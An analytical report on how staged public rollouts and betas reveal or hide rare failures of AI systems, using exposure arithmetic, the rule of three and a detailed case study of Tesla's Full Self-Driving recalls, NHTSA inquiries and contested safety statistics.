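# What Rapid Public Beta Expansion Reveals and Hides About AI System Risk

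## What a public test can show: exposure, rare failures and the delay before detection

Developers of AI systems often release a product to a small group of people and then widen access in steps. Use by each group reveals faults that testing inside the company missed, and gives the developer a reason to let in the next group. OpenAI released Dots this way. Dots are assistants that take on standing tasks for a ChatGPT subscriber, such as watching an internet bill for price rises, and keep working between conversations. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for Pro subscribers only. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two reasons for the limit: the feature uses a lot of computing power, and a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. In November OpenAI tried Dots with selected subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan,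 according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), and on December 2 it opened them to all Plus subscribers. The company credited efficiency gains for the expansion, while *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) attributed it to rivalry with Meta's competing assistant. Costs and competition can affect how quickly a developer widens access as much as what it has learned about risk.

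The Dots release was a staged rollout, in which a developer releases a system to successively larger groups and decides at each step whether to continue, pause or withdraw. The subscription plans served as access tiers, which are classes of users who get a given model, or a version with given safeguards, while others do not. In a public beta, a developer releases a system it still calls unfinished to people outside the company for ordinary use. Public betas often expand in steps too, and the arithmetic below applies whether or not the developer uses the word "beta". A canary release is shorter. The developer sends a change to a small share of users or machines and compares them with a control group that did not get it.

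In supervised driving, software drives the car while a human must watch the road and take over when needed. In driverless operation, no human in the car has that responsibility. In both cases, people in the next lane are bystanders, meaning they bear some of the system's risk but neither use it nor agreed to its use. On-screen software also has bystanders. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that helps to rearrange shifts at a volunteer event, where a mistake would affect volunteers who may never have heard of the product.

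What a public test can reveal depends on its exposure, how rare the failures are, and the detection delay. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, counted in miles, requests, conversations or user-days (one person using the system for one day). A rare failure is one that occurs so infrequently per unit of exposure that pre-release testing is likely to miss it. Detection delay is the time from when a failure first occurs to when someone able to stop it recognises it.

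### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a failure strikes with a small probability p in each unit of exposure, and that the units are independent of one another. One unit passes without the failure with probability 1 − p, and n units in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). The chance of seeing the failure at least once is whatever remains:

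1 − e^(−rate × exposure)

A test of 10,000 user-days has a 99% chance of missing a fault that occurs on average once per million user-days. A test of a million user-days still has a 37% chance of missing it, even though one case is expected. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault needs three million user-days, because the chance of seeing no cases is then e^(−3), or about 0.05.

The same figure of three determines which failure rates a clean record can rule out. If n independent trials produce no failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30. A surgeon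 with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 1%, but that record alone cannot support a claim of 0.1%.

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To get such a probability, an assessor has to start with some judgement about the system and update it with the test results, as Bayesian methods do.

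### How many miles for road deaths

Road deaths show how much testing this arithmetic requires when failures are both grave and rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death before a developer could claim with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

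That is the easiest case, because it assumes the cars have a perfect record and the goal is only to show that they match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure the rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they are 20% better than human drivers.

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
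|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Showing an improvement takes so many more miles because the test has to separate two similar numbers that both vary by chance. Over 5 billion miles, human driving at the 2013 rate would produce about 54 deaths, and a fleet 20% safer would produce about 43. Chance alone typically shifts a count of 43 by six or seven in either direction, and a test at 95% confidence requires a gap of about 11. The expected gap just reaches 11 at 5 billion miles, so half of all such tests would still fall short. Raising the chance of success to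 80% takes the 11 billion miles in the table. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance, and for a fleet only 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles.

Even these figures make the method look better than it is, because they assume the human rate is known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark changes during the decades a fleet needs to demonstrate its safety. Official counts of injuries and crashes also miss many cases.

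Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million autonomous miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported passing 200 million miles with no human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). That is enough to compare injuries and crashes, but still far too few miles to show a 20% reduction in deaths.

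Trustworthy evidence from before the road test can reduce the number of miles needed. Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million fatality-free miles to support the claim that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident would need 476 million. Most of the saving comes from the starting belief, which may be wrong.

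*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) shows how much a possible mistake in the safety argument raises the upper bound on a new system's risk. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the chance of an accident per flight is at most one in a billion, but concedes that it could be as high as one in a thousand if the safety argument contains a mistake. The upper bound on the risk of the next flight is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or roughly one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times higher than one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The bound falls only slowly as the system operates without accidents.

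So developers will usually go ahead without statistical proof. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept this for self-driving cars and propose stricter monitoring after release in exchange for less certainty at the time of release. How well this works depends on how quickly monitoring catches a fault.

### More users find a fault sooner and suffer more from it

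The fault that occurs once per million user-days would first appear after an average of 100 days with 10,000 users. With 10 million users, it would occur ten times a day on average. Suppose the developer takes seven days after the first case to recognise the problem and stop it.

| Users | Cases per day | Average wait for the first case | Further cases during a seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
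| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 days | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 days | 0.7 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 day | 7 |
| 10 million | 10 | 2.4 hours | 70 |

In every row, it takes a million user-days on average to discover the failure, and one person is harmed in the process. A larger pool reaches that exposure in fewer calendar days, but more people are then harmed while the developer works out what has gone wrong, a thousand times as many in the last row as in the first. Cutting that delay from seven days to one would reduce the 70 further cases to 10, the same reduction as shrinking the pool to a seventh of its size.

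Engineers who run large online services reason in the same way. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a defective update that makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. Sending the update 5% of traffic instead of all of it reduces the failures from 20% of all requests to 1%. The harm is proportional to the traffic exposed, provided detection takes equally long in both cases.

Detection delay has two parts, and only the first gets shorter as the pool grows. The first is the wait for enough cases to reveal a pattern. A single odd case may look like an accident or a user's mistake, so the developer may need, say, five. Five cases take about 500 days to appear among 10,000 users and half a day among 10 million, but the number of cases is the same. The second part is the time someone needs to read the reports, reproduce the fault, decide what to do and ship a fix. If that takes a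 week, there will be about five cases in total in the small pool and about 75 in the large one. A large pool therefore works best for faults that are hard to recognise from one example and quick to repair, and worst when each case is serious and the investigation is slow.

Starting with a small test helps, but a clean result rules out less than developers may suppose. If 10,000 people use the system for 100 days without incident, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to three per million user-days. At 10 million users, that would mean up to 30 cases a day, or 210 during a seven-day delay before detection. A disaster could therefore still occur in the wider public even though none occurred among the test's users, and any tighter estimate of the failure rate requires a forecast beyond the sample.

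*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a rule for pacing an expansion. Past use without a mishap supports confidence in a limited amount of further use, called the confidence horizon. If an assessor starts out about 92% confident that the system has no relevant fault, the horizon at 95% confidence is five times the past use. In the small test above, a million user-days without a mishap would therefore support five million more. Ten thousand users would reach that limit in 500 days, while ten million would reach it in half a day.

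Less abrupt growth can matter too. In Bishop and colleagues' example, a vehicle fleet grows at a constant rate for five years, after which its record supports confidence in another 7.2 years of operation. A fourfold jump in production cuts that horizon to 4.5 years, and it takes about three more years without a mishap to recover. They add that strong confidence in a complete absence of faults is suitable for simple machines in closed sites, such as a mine, but would rarely be suitable for complex software that relies on machine learning. So even the half-day horizon is optimistic for a chatbot or a car on public roads.

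### What the sums take for granted

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, the test users resemble the later ones, someone notices each failure, harm appears quickly, and the software stays the same. None of these assumptions holds fully in practice. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* grants that such assumptions are normally wrong but still defends using them, because if the evidence falls short even under ideal conditions, the safety claim was overoptimistic.

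Trials are not independent when they repeat one another. Three thousand clean conversations appear to bound the failure rate at one in 1,000, but if 30 people held 100 near-identical conversations each, the sample behaves more like 30 trials, and the bound is closer to one in ten. Miles driven back and forth on the same road have the same weakness. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. To that assessor, a long run of successes could mean either that the software rarely fails or that the miles are so alike that one success nearly guarantees the next. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. That is reasonable for isolated crashes, but much less so for a fault in a shared server or model, which can affect many users in the same hour.

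Early users also differ from later ones. Pro subscribers to ChatGPT pay at least $100 a month, and people who pay that much probably use it differently from those who get it in a cheaper plan. A change in the mix of users can change the failure rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a fault affects only people in a mental health crisis, once per 10,000 of their user-days. If they make up 1% of the beta, the overall rate is one per million user-days; if they make up 5% of the later public, it is five per million. Jang points out that the risks in a new city can't be treated as another sample of the risks in the old ones. The number of users can matter too, since some defects appear only under heavy load, which a small test never creates.

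A test may also record no failures because nobody looked for them or reported them. If users report one failure in ten, the upper limit that the rule of three puts on the failure rate rises tenfold. Records that log each failure may still omit what kind it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how that omission affects a safety claim. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving system's manoeuvre proceed or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log that records only "failure" does not distinguish the two. The paper finds that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. With better logging, a car that brakes and stops safely still leaves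 no direct evidence of whether it had to brake, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

A test is less likely to reveal a harm that takes time to appear. Suppose an injury takes 60 days to show. In a 100-day test, only the first 40 days of use can produce a visible case before the test ends, so the chance that 10,000 users reveal the once-per-million fault drops from 63% to 33%. With 10 million users, the fault causes ten new cases a day, and about 600 people are already affected when the first symptom appears. Growing dependence on a chatbot or a slow leak of personal data may not be visible at once, as a crash is. For harms like these, a quick expansion loses much of its main advantage, which is early warning.

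### Why a new version partly resets the count

The remaining assumption, that the software stays the same, does not hold in a beta, because developers run betas in order to change the product. Each change makes the existing record weaker evidence about the system now in use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. Jang, writing about insurance, likewise treats each release as a discontinuous change in the risk.

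The rule leaves less evidence for each version. If 275 million fatality-free miles are spread evenly over ten versions, each has 27.5 million, which is only enough to rule out a death rate more than ten times the human one. Frequent updates limit small tests most. A chatbot with 10,000 test users and a new version every week collects 70,000 user-days per version, so the once-per-million fault has a 7% chance of appearing before the next update.

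Discarding evidence from earlier versions is wasteful if the developer can show that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many new miles are needed, depending on how confident the assessor is that this is true. In their example, version A has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough under their strong starting belief to support parity with human drivers at 95% confidence. The developer then replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, all 69 million miles carry over and B needs no new ones. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

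Counterintuitively, the last figure exceeds what A needed from scratch. This is because the assessor had strong engineering evidence for A before it went on the road, while the calculation assumes only that B is probably no worse than A. An assessor with equally good direct evidence about B could use that instead. The model also implies that, beyond a certain point, more clean miles for A increase the miles that B needs, because a very long clean record makes it likely that A is nearly perfect but does not reduce the doubt that B might be worse.

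Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor can therefore be 90% confident that summer is no worse. But 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter evidence levels off. The paper keeps the software unchanged in this example and leaves updates to future work.

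The argument that an update is no worse than the previous version has to rest on what changed. It is strongest when a developer alters one small component and can check everything it affects, or when a simple safety system, separate from the part that changed, continues to catch the dangerous errors. Retraining a model provides neither assurance by itself, because it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Bishop and colleagues warn that with machine learning, even attempts to remove defects may just move the failure rate up and down with no clear improvement. For the chatbot that changes every week, only the 70,000 user-days since the last update count fully as evidence.

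## Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta: from 2,000 drivers to more than a million

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is an optional package for Tesla cars that steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets and highways. The driver must supervise it and remains responsible for the car. Tesla released it to a small group of owners in 2020 as "FSD Beta" and renamed it "FSD (Supervised)" in 2024. The number of users has grown more than 800-fold since the summer of 2021. Tesla kept replacing the software during that time, so the safety record mixes evidence from many versions.

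### How Tesla widened access

About 2,000 people were testing the beta before autumn 2021. That September, Tesla let other owners request access and admitted them based on a Safety Score. The car recorded how often its driver braked hard, turned aggressively, followed too closely or triggered collision warnings. It also recorded whether Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, had shut itself off because the driver ignored its reminders. Tesla combined these into a score out of 100 and admitted drivers with perfect scores first, then those with lower scores. It had 160,000 testers by September 2022. Later that year it dropped the score requirement for North American customers who had paid for the package, and by February 2023 it had up to 400,000 testers.

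Starting with careful drivers was a sensible precaution, since they are presumably better at catching the software's mistakes, but it also made the early record a poor guide to how other drivers would fare. Suppose the same software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles for everyone. Drivers who miss one error in 500 will crash once per 5 million miles, while drivers who miss one in 100 will crash once per million. The score was also an indirect measure, because it mostly measured how people drove by hand, whereas the beta needed people who could watch a machine drive well for an hour and still react when it did not. Owners also knew that Tesla was scoring them and could drive more gently than usual until they got access.

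| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 2021 | about 2,000 | Testers |
| October 2021 | 11,704 | Cars in that month's recall of a beta release |
| September 2022 | 160,000 | Testers |
| February 2023 | 362,758 | Cars with the beta installed or about to receive it |
| December 2025 | 1.10 million | Active subscriptions |
| June 2026 | 1.48 million | Active subscriptions |
| September 2026 | 1.74 million | Active subscriptions |

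The counts for December 2025 and June 2026 come from Tesla's quarterly results. The newest count comes from *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026), which points out that "subscriptions" includes people who bought Full Self-Driving outright. This definition follows the 2025 pay package of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

Subscriber counts measure exposure only roughly, because some people use FSD for every trip and others hardly at all. Miles driven are a better measure, and Tesla's customers passed 10 billion supervised miles in May 2026. If each user drives 20 miles a day with FSD, a failure that occurs once per 100 million miles would appear about every three days among the 1.74 million users of September 2026, compared with once in almost seven years among 2,000 testers.

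### A fault found overnight

Version 10.3, released in October 2021, shows a beta working about as well as a beta can. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives the chronology. Tesla sent the release to its testers late on Saturday, October 23. On Sunday morning they began to report false collision warnings and sudden braking for no reason. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or restored an earlier version. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. When Tesla filed the recall report on Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the fix, and the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

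The cause was a lapse in communication between two chips in the car's computer, which could happen when one of them woke from a low-power state, for instance after Sentry Mode, which monitors a parked car. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could assign a negative speed to a nearby vehicle. When they did, the car would warn of a collision that was not coming, or brake for one. An owner could trigger the fault just by leaving Sentry Mode on overnight and driving off in the morning.

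Almost everything about this fault made it easy to detect quickly. It was common enough to show up on the first morning, drivers felt it at once, and engineers could reproduce it at will. A release to a tenth of the 11,704 cars might well have revealed it the same Sunday and spared the other 10,500. The emergency measures also left some cars driving without automatic emergency braking for about a day.

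### Behaviour that testers did not report as a fault

A beta test reveals much less when users see nothing wrong. In early 2022, Tesla recalled cars with the beta because they could roll through stop signs. Tesla had built this function in on purpose, and according to Consumer Reports, the recall covered cars with a firmware version numbered from 2020. Tesla issued the recall the day after its second meeting about the function with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. More testers would have produced more rolling stops but probably few complaints, because human drivers often roll through stop signs too.

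The much larger recall of February 2023 also began with the regulator. Fortune (2023) called it the most serious action yet against Tesla. On January 25, NHTSA told the company that it had concerns about four behaviours and asked for a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes them:

- driving through certain intersections on a yellow light that had been showing for some time;
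- how long the car stood still at some stop signs, particularly with nobody else at the intersection;
- adjusting its speed where the limit changes;
- moving out of a turn-only lane in order to carry straight on.

Tesla recalled 362,758 cars but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. The earliest claim dates from May 2019, before the beta existed, so some of the 18 may concern other features.

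Eighteen claims from more than 360,000 cars is at most one per 20,000. The behaviours may have been rare, as Tesla maintained, or warranty claims may have missed them, because a driver whose car hurries through a late yellow light has nothing to repair. The recall applied to every version of the beta before the fix, so Tesla had gone from 2,000 testers to hundreds of thousands with these behaviours in place. The remedy was another update, and according to Tesla's *Over-the-Air (OTA) recall* notice, the change for yellow lights is a calculation that weighs how hard the car would have to brake against how long it would need to clear the intersection.

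### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into more serious traffic violations, covering an estimated 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Forty-four were complaints to the agency. The rest came from the press and from the reports manufacturers must file on certain crashes.

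In most of the reports, the car either enters an intersection against a red light or enters a lane meant for oncoming traffic, during a turn or by crossing a double yellow line. NHTSA had six manufacturer reports of crashes in which the car entered against a red light, four of them with injuries, and 19 further allegations of red-light failures from drivers and the press. In at least some of the crashes, the car seemed to have stopped completely and then moved off while the light was still red. A smaller group of reports concerned cars that went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for going straight. That resembles the fourth behaviour in the 2023 recall, though the documents do not show that the cause is the same.

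NHTSA is particularly interested in whether a driver can supervise such moves. A driver whose car has stopped properly at a red light has little reason to hold a foot over the brake, and if the car then sets off, the driver may have about a second to notice and react. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. Errors like this cause more crashes than their frequency alone would suggest, because drivers have trouble catching them in time.

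By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 manufacturer crash reports and 4 press reports, 80 in all, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The increase since October does not show that the software was getting worse, because news of an inquiry prompts people to report incidents they hadn't reported before, and the fleet was driving more miles. To turn the count into a rate, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven each month with FSD on and with it off. It also asked for the software version, map version and exact coordinates of every incident.

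### One intersection in Maryland

The coordinates matter because several of the red-light incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned of this partly through the state's police and transport authority, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that intersection.

A fleet-wide average would almost certainly not have revealed this. If 50 cars a day using FSD meet a red light at such a place and one in 100 drives through it, there is one violation every two days. Cars with Tesla's newest FSD computer drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in North America in 2025, or about 5 million a day, so this intersection would add roughly one violation per 10 million miles to their average, too few to notice in a national figure. Yet a commuter using FSD who meets that red light 250 times a year would have a 92% chance of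 at least one violation, and bystanders crossing on green would face the same danger every other day.

The risk here was concentrated at one intersection, whereas the usual exposure calculations assume it is spread evenly over the miles driven. Ten million miles without incident elsewhere are no evidence that the system can handle this intersection. But a fault tied to a place is easy to investigate once someone spots the pattern, because engineers can drive there and watch it happen. People with local knowledge may well spot it before the developer does, since three similar crashes at one set of lights would stand out more to a local police force than to a company tracking millions of cars.

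A fix can also be limited to the place where the fault was found. If the car misread the signals in Joppa because of how they hang or which lane they face, it may also misread signals at other intersections with the same layout. NHTSA's notice does not describe what Tesla changed, so it is unclear whether drivers elsewhere benefited.

### Crashes in glare and airborne dust

NHTSA's files on low visibility show a more serious fault that stayed hidden for longer. FSD relies on cameras. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and introduced software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. When it closed that first stage on March 18, 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed,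 the system failed to recognise common conditions such as glare or material in the air, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. The file does not establish when Tesla first learned of the crash, so the delay may have been in discovering, investigating or reporting it. Customers kept using the system in the meantime. According to Tesla's mileage data in *Article 39*, cars with its newest FSD computer drove about 186 million miles with FSD in North America in the first half of 2024, and older cars added to that total.

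The update also did not deal with the whole problem. By Tesla's own analysis, it might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD consistently, so the figures for serious crashes depend on an inconsistent search. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. A larger fleet does not correct this kind of error, because if the search finds half of the relevant crashes in 100 million miles, it will also find about half of them in 10 billion.

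Driver supervision may also help less than usual here, because low sun or blowing dust can blind a person and a camera at the same moment. A risk calculation that treats the driver and the software as independent safeguards, each likely to catch what the other misses, will be too optimistic for these conditions.

NHTSA has moved the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage, which can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million cars. In its opening notice, NHTSA said it was concerned about the updated detection software as well as the original, and would examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

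### Testing the claim of one major collision per 5.3 million miles

Tesla reaches a very different conclusion about the same fleet. It has claimed that drivers using FSD have one major collision per 5.3 million miles, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which would make driving with FSD eight times safer. FSD has been used for too many miles for chance to explain such a gap, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

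The two figures are based on different kinds of crashes. Tesla's major collisions are those that set off airbags or similar restraints, which the car records automatically. For the national figure, Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles in the United States by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. If two cars collide and only one needs a tow, both count in the national figure, even if no airbag went off. This makes the average driver look worse than Tesla's own definition would. If only half of those vehicles had an airbag deployment, the national average would be one per 1.3 million miles, and Tesla's advantage would shrink from eightfold to fourfold.

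Other differences make Tesla look worse in the comparison. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are never reported to police, whereas Tesla's cars record crashes whether or not anyone calls the police. The national mileage also includes lorries, while the crash sample leaves out crashes in which no passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could push the national average in either direction. Its separate national figures for highways and other roads are even less reliable, because Tesla had no matching national data and split the total in the proportions it sees among its own manually driven cars.

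Road mix affects the comparison because highways have fewer crashes per mile. In 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% for newer Teslas that people drove by hand. If FSD and human drivers both had one major collision per 8 million highway miles and one per 2 million miles elsewhere, the human drivers' road mix would give one collision per 3.1 million miles overall, and FSD's would give one per 3.8 million. FSD would go about 24% farther between collisions without driving any more safely. That difference is worth correcting for, but it would explain only a small part of an eightfold gap.

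The cars themselves probably explain more. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, and many lack automatic emergency braking. The effect of these differences can be roughly estimated from Tesla's European evidence, which compares FSD with two groups of hand-driven Teslas: newer ones with active safety features such as automatic braking, and older ones without them. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

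| Road | Major collisions with FSD, against newer hand-driven Teslas | Against older hand-driven Teslas | Newer against older Teslas, both driven by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial roads | 69% lower | 90% lower | about 68% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 50% lower | 74% lower | about 48% lower |
| Local streets | 40% lower | 71% lower | about 52% lower |

When people were driving, the newer cars had between a third and a half as many major collisions as the older ones. Some of that difference will be due to the owners and where they live, but much of the advantage over the average car exists before anyone switches FSD on. Compared with similar Teslas on the same class of road, FSD has between 1.7 and 3.2 times fewer major collisions, which is a good result if it holds up, but far from eight times fewer.

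### Tesla's evidence for Europe

Tesla compiled this evidence to persuade European regulators to exempt FSD from rules it does not meet, and it answers the criticism better than the headline claim does. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, and uses the national average as support. That ranking seems right, because the same sensors record both groups, collisions are defined the same way in each, and Tesla separates the results by class of road. FSD also compares well on events that are more common than crashes. Cars using it had 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking than newer cars driven by hand.

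Tesla also lists what it cannot control for across the fleet:

- traffic density and congestion;
- weather and the state of the road surface;
- time of day and lighting;
- the difficulty of the situation, such as unprotected turns, busy merges or construction zones.

It warns that drivers may choose to use FSD in some of these conditions and not in others, and that the results are associations rather than the causal estimates a randomised experiment would give. The second and third items include the glare and obscured air covered by the low-visibility inquiry. The fleet-wide comparison therefore cannot show how FSD compares with a human driver in the conditions that worry the regulator most.

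Suppose difficult conditions carry five times the collision risk of easy ones, and make up 25% of hand-driven miles but only 5% of FSD miles, because people prefer to drive themselves in a downpour. FSD would then show 40% fewer collisions even if it drove only as well as people do. That would account for the whole difference on local streets, where people use FSD least. A more extreme imbalance would be needed to produce the 69% difference on arterial roads. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD could plausibly explain part of Tesla's advantage, and on some roads all of it, but nobody outside the company can tell how much without data on when drivers switch the system on and off.

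Tesla tried to fill the gap with controlled tests in Europe. Its engineering cars covered over 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that it attributed to FSD. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one collision per 264,000 miles, so it could not show that FSD was even as safe as Tesla's estimate for the average American driver. A second test put the system through more than 230,000 encounters with features such as crossings and traffic lights on fixed routes in six cities. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events and split the results by weather and time of day, but repeated runs over one route are not independent trials. Cars failed about 77 of 6,974 roundabout tests (about 1%), though never dangerously by Tesla's criteria.

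By October 2026, nine EU countries had allowed FSD, and more than 100,000 European users had driven over 160 million kilometres with it, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. That is more than a hundred times the distance the engineers drove, but customers drove it after approval.

The mix of roads can also make FSD look worse than it is. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, argues that FSD is deteriorating. Crashes with airbag deployment in Teslas using driver assistance rose over a year by 186% on city roads, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026, and by 160% on highways, to 536. But these counts aren't adjusted for mileage, which was also growing quickly. The newsletter also notes a decline in Tesla's figures for miles per collision. Over roughly the same period, the share of FSD miles driven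 off highways rose from 36% to 42%. At the collision rates supposed above, that shift alone would raise collisions per mile by about 9%, even if the software drove just as well as before.

### Crashes that the driver prevented

All of these rates describe a car with a person watching it. A supervised crash needs two things to go wrong: the software makes an error that would end in a collision, and the driver does not correct it in time. The crash rate is roughly the product of the two:

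supervised crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × share that the driver misses

If the software makes such an error every 53,000 miles and drivers miss 1% of these errors, there is one crash per 5.3 million miles. If the software is ten times better, with an error every 530,000 miles, but drivers have grown so used to it that they miss 10%, the crash rate is the same. Nobody could distinguish the two systems by their crash records, although without a driver the first would crash ten times as often.

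Tesla makes much the same point in its own defence, attributing the low collision rates to an integrated approach that includes the driver's ability to take over and the cabin monitoring that keeps the driver attentive. It objects to judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone. This is fair for a system sold as supervised driving, since the public is exposed to the car and the driver together. It also means that 10 billion supervised miles cannot by themselves support a claim about driverless operation.

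Takeovers would be the missing evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Drivers take over to avoid collisions, but also because they are in a hurry or want a different lane, and only a reconstruction of the event can tell these cases apart. In December 2025, NHTSA requested some of the information this would require. Its definition of the defect includes attempted violations as well as completed ones. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the violation and an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. But the request covers only incidents that came to Tesla's attention, and a driver who brakes in time and drives on may leave no report.

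The masking can also change over time without any change to the software. If errors become rarer, drivers get less practice at catching them and may stop expecting them. They could then miss a larger share of errors while the crash rate stays flat, so the system would look stable until it handled a situation badly and the driver was no longer ready to intervene.

### What the robotaxis add

Tesla's robotaxi record does not show how the software would perform alone, because safety monitors in the cars may have prevented some crashes. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with a modified version of FSD. By early 2026 it had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000, most of them with monitors aboard. That rate is more than ninety times the rate for FSD customers, one per 5.3 million miles, but the two are not directly comparable. The robotaxi total can include a scrape at parking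 speed or another driver hitting a stopped car, while the customer figure includes only collisions that set off the restraints. Robotaxis also drive on city streets, while most FSD miles are on highways, where driving is easier.

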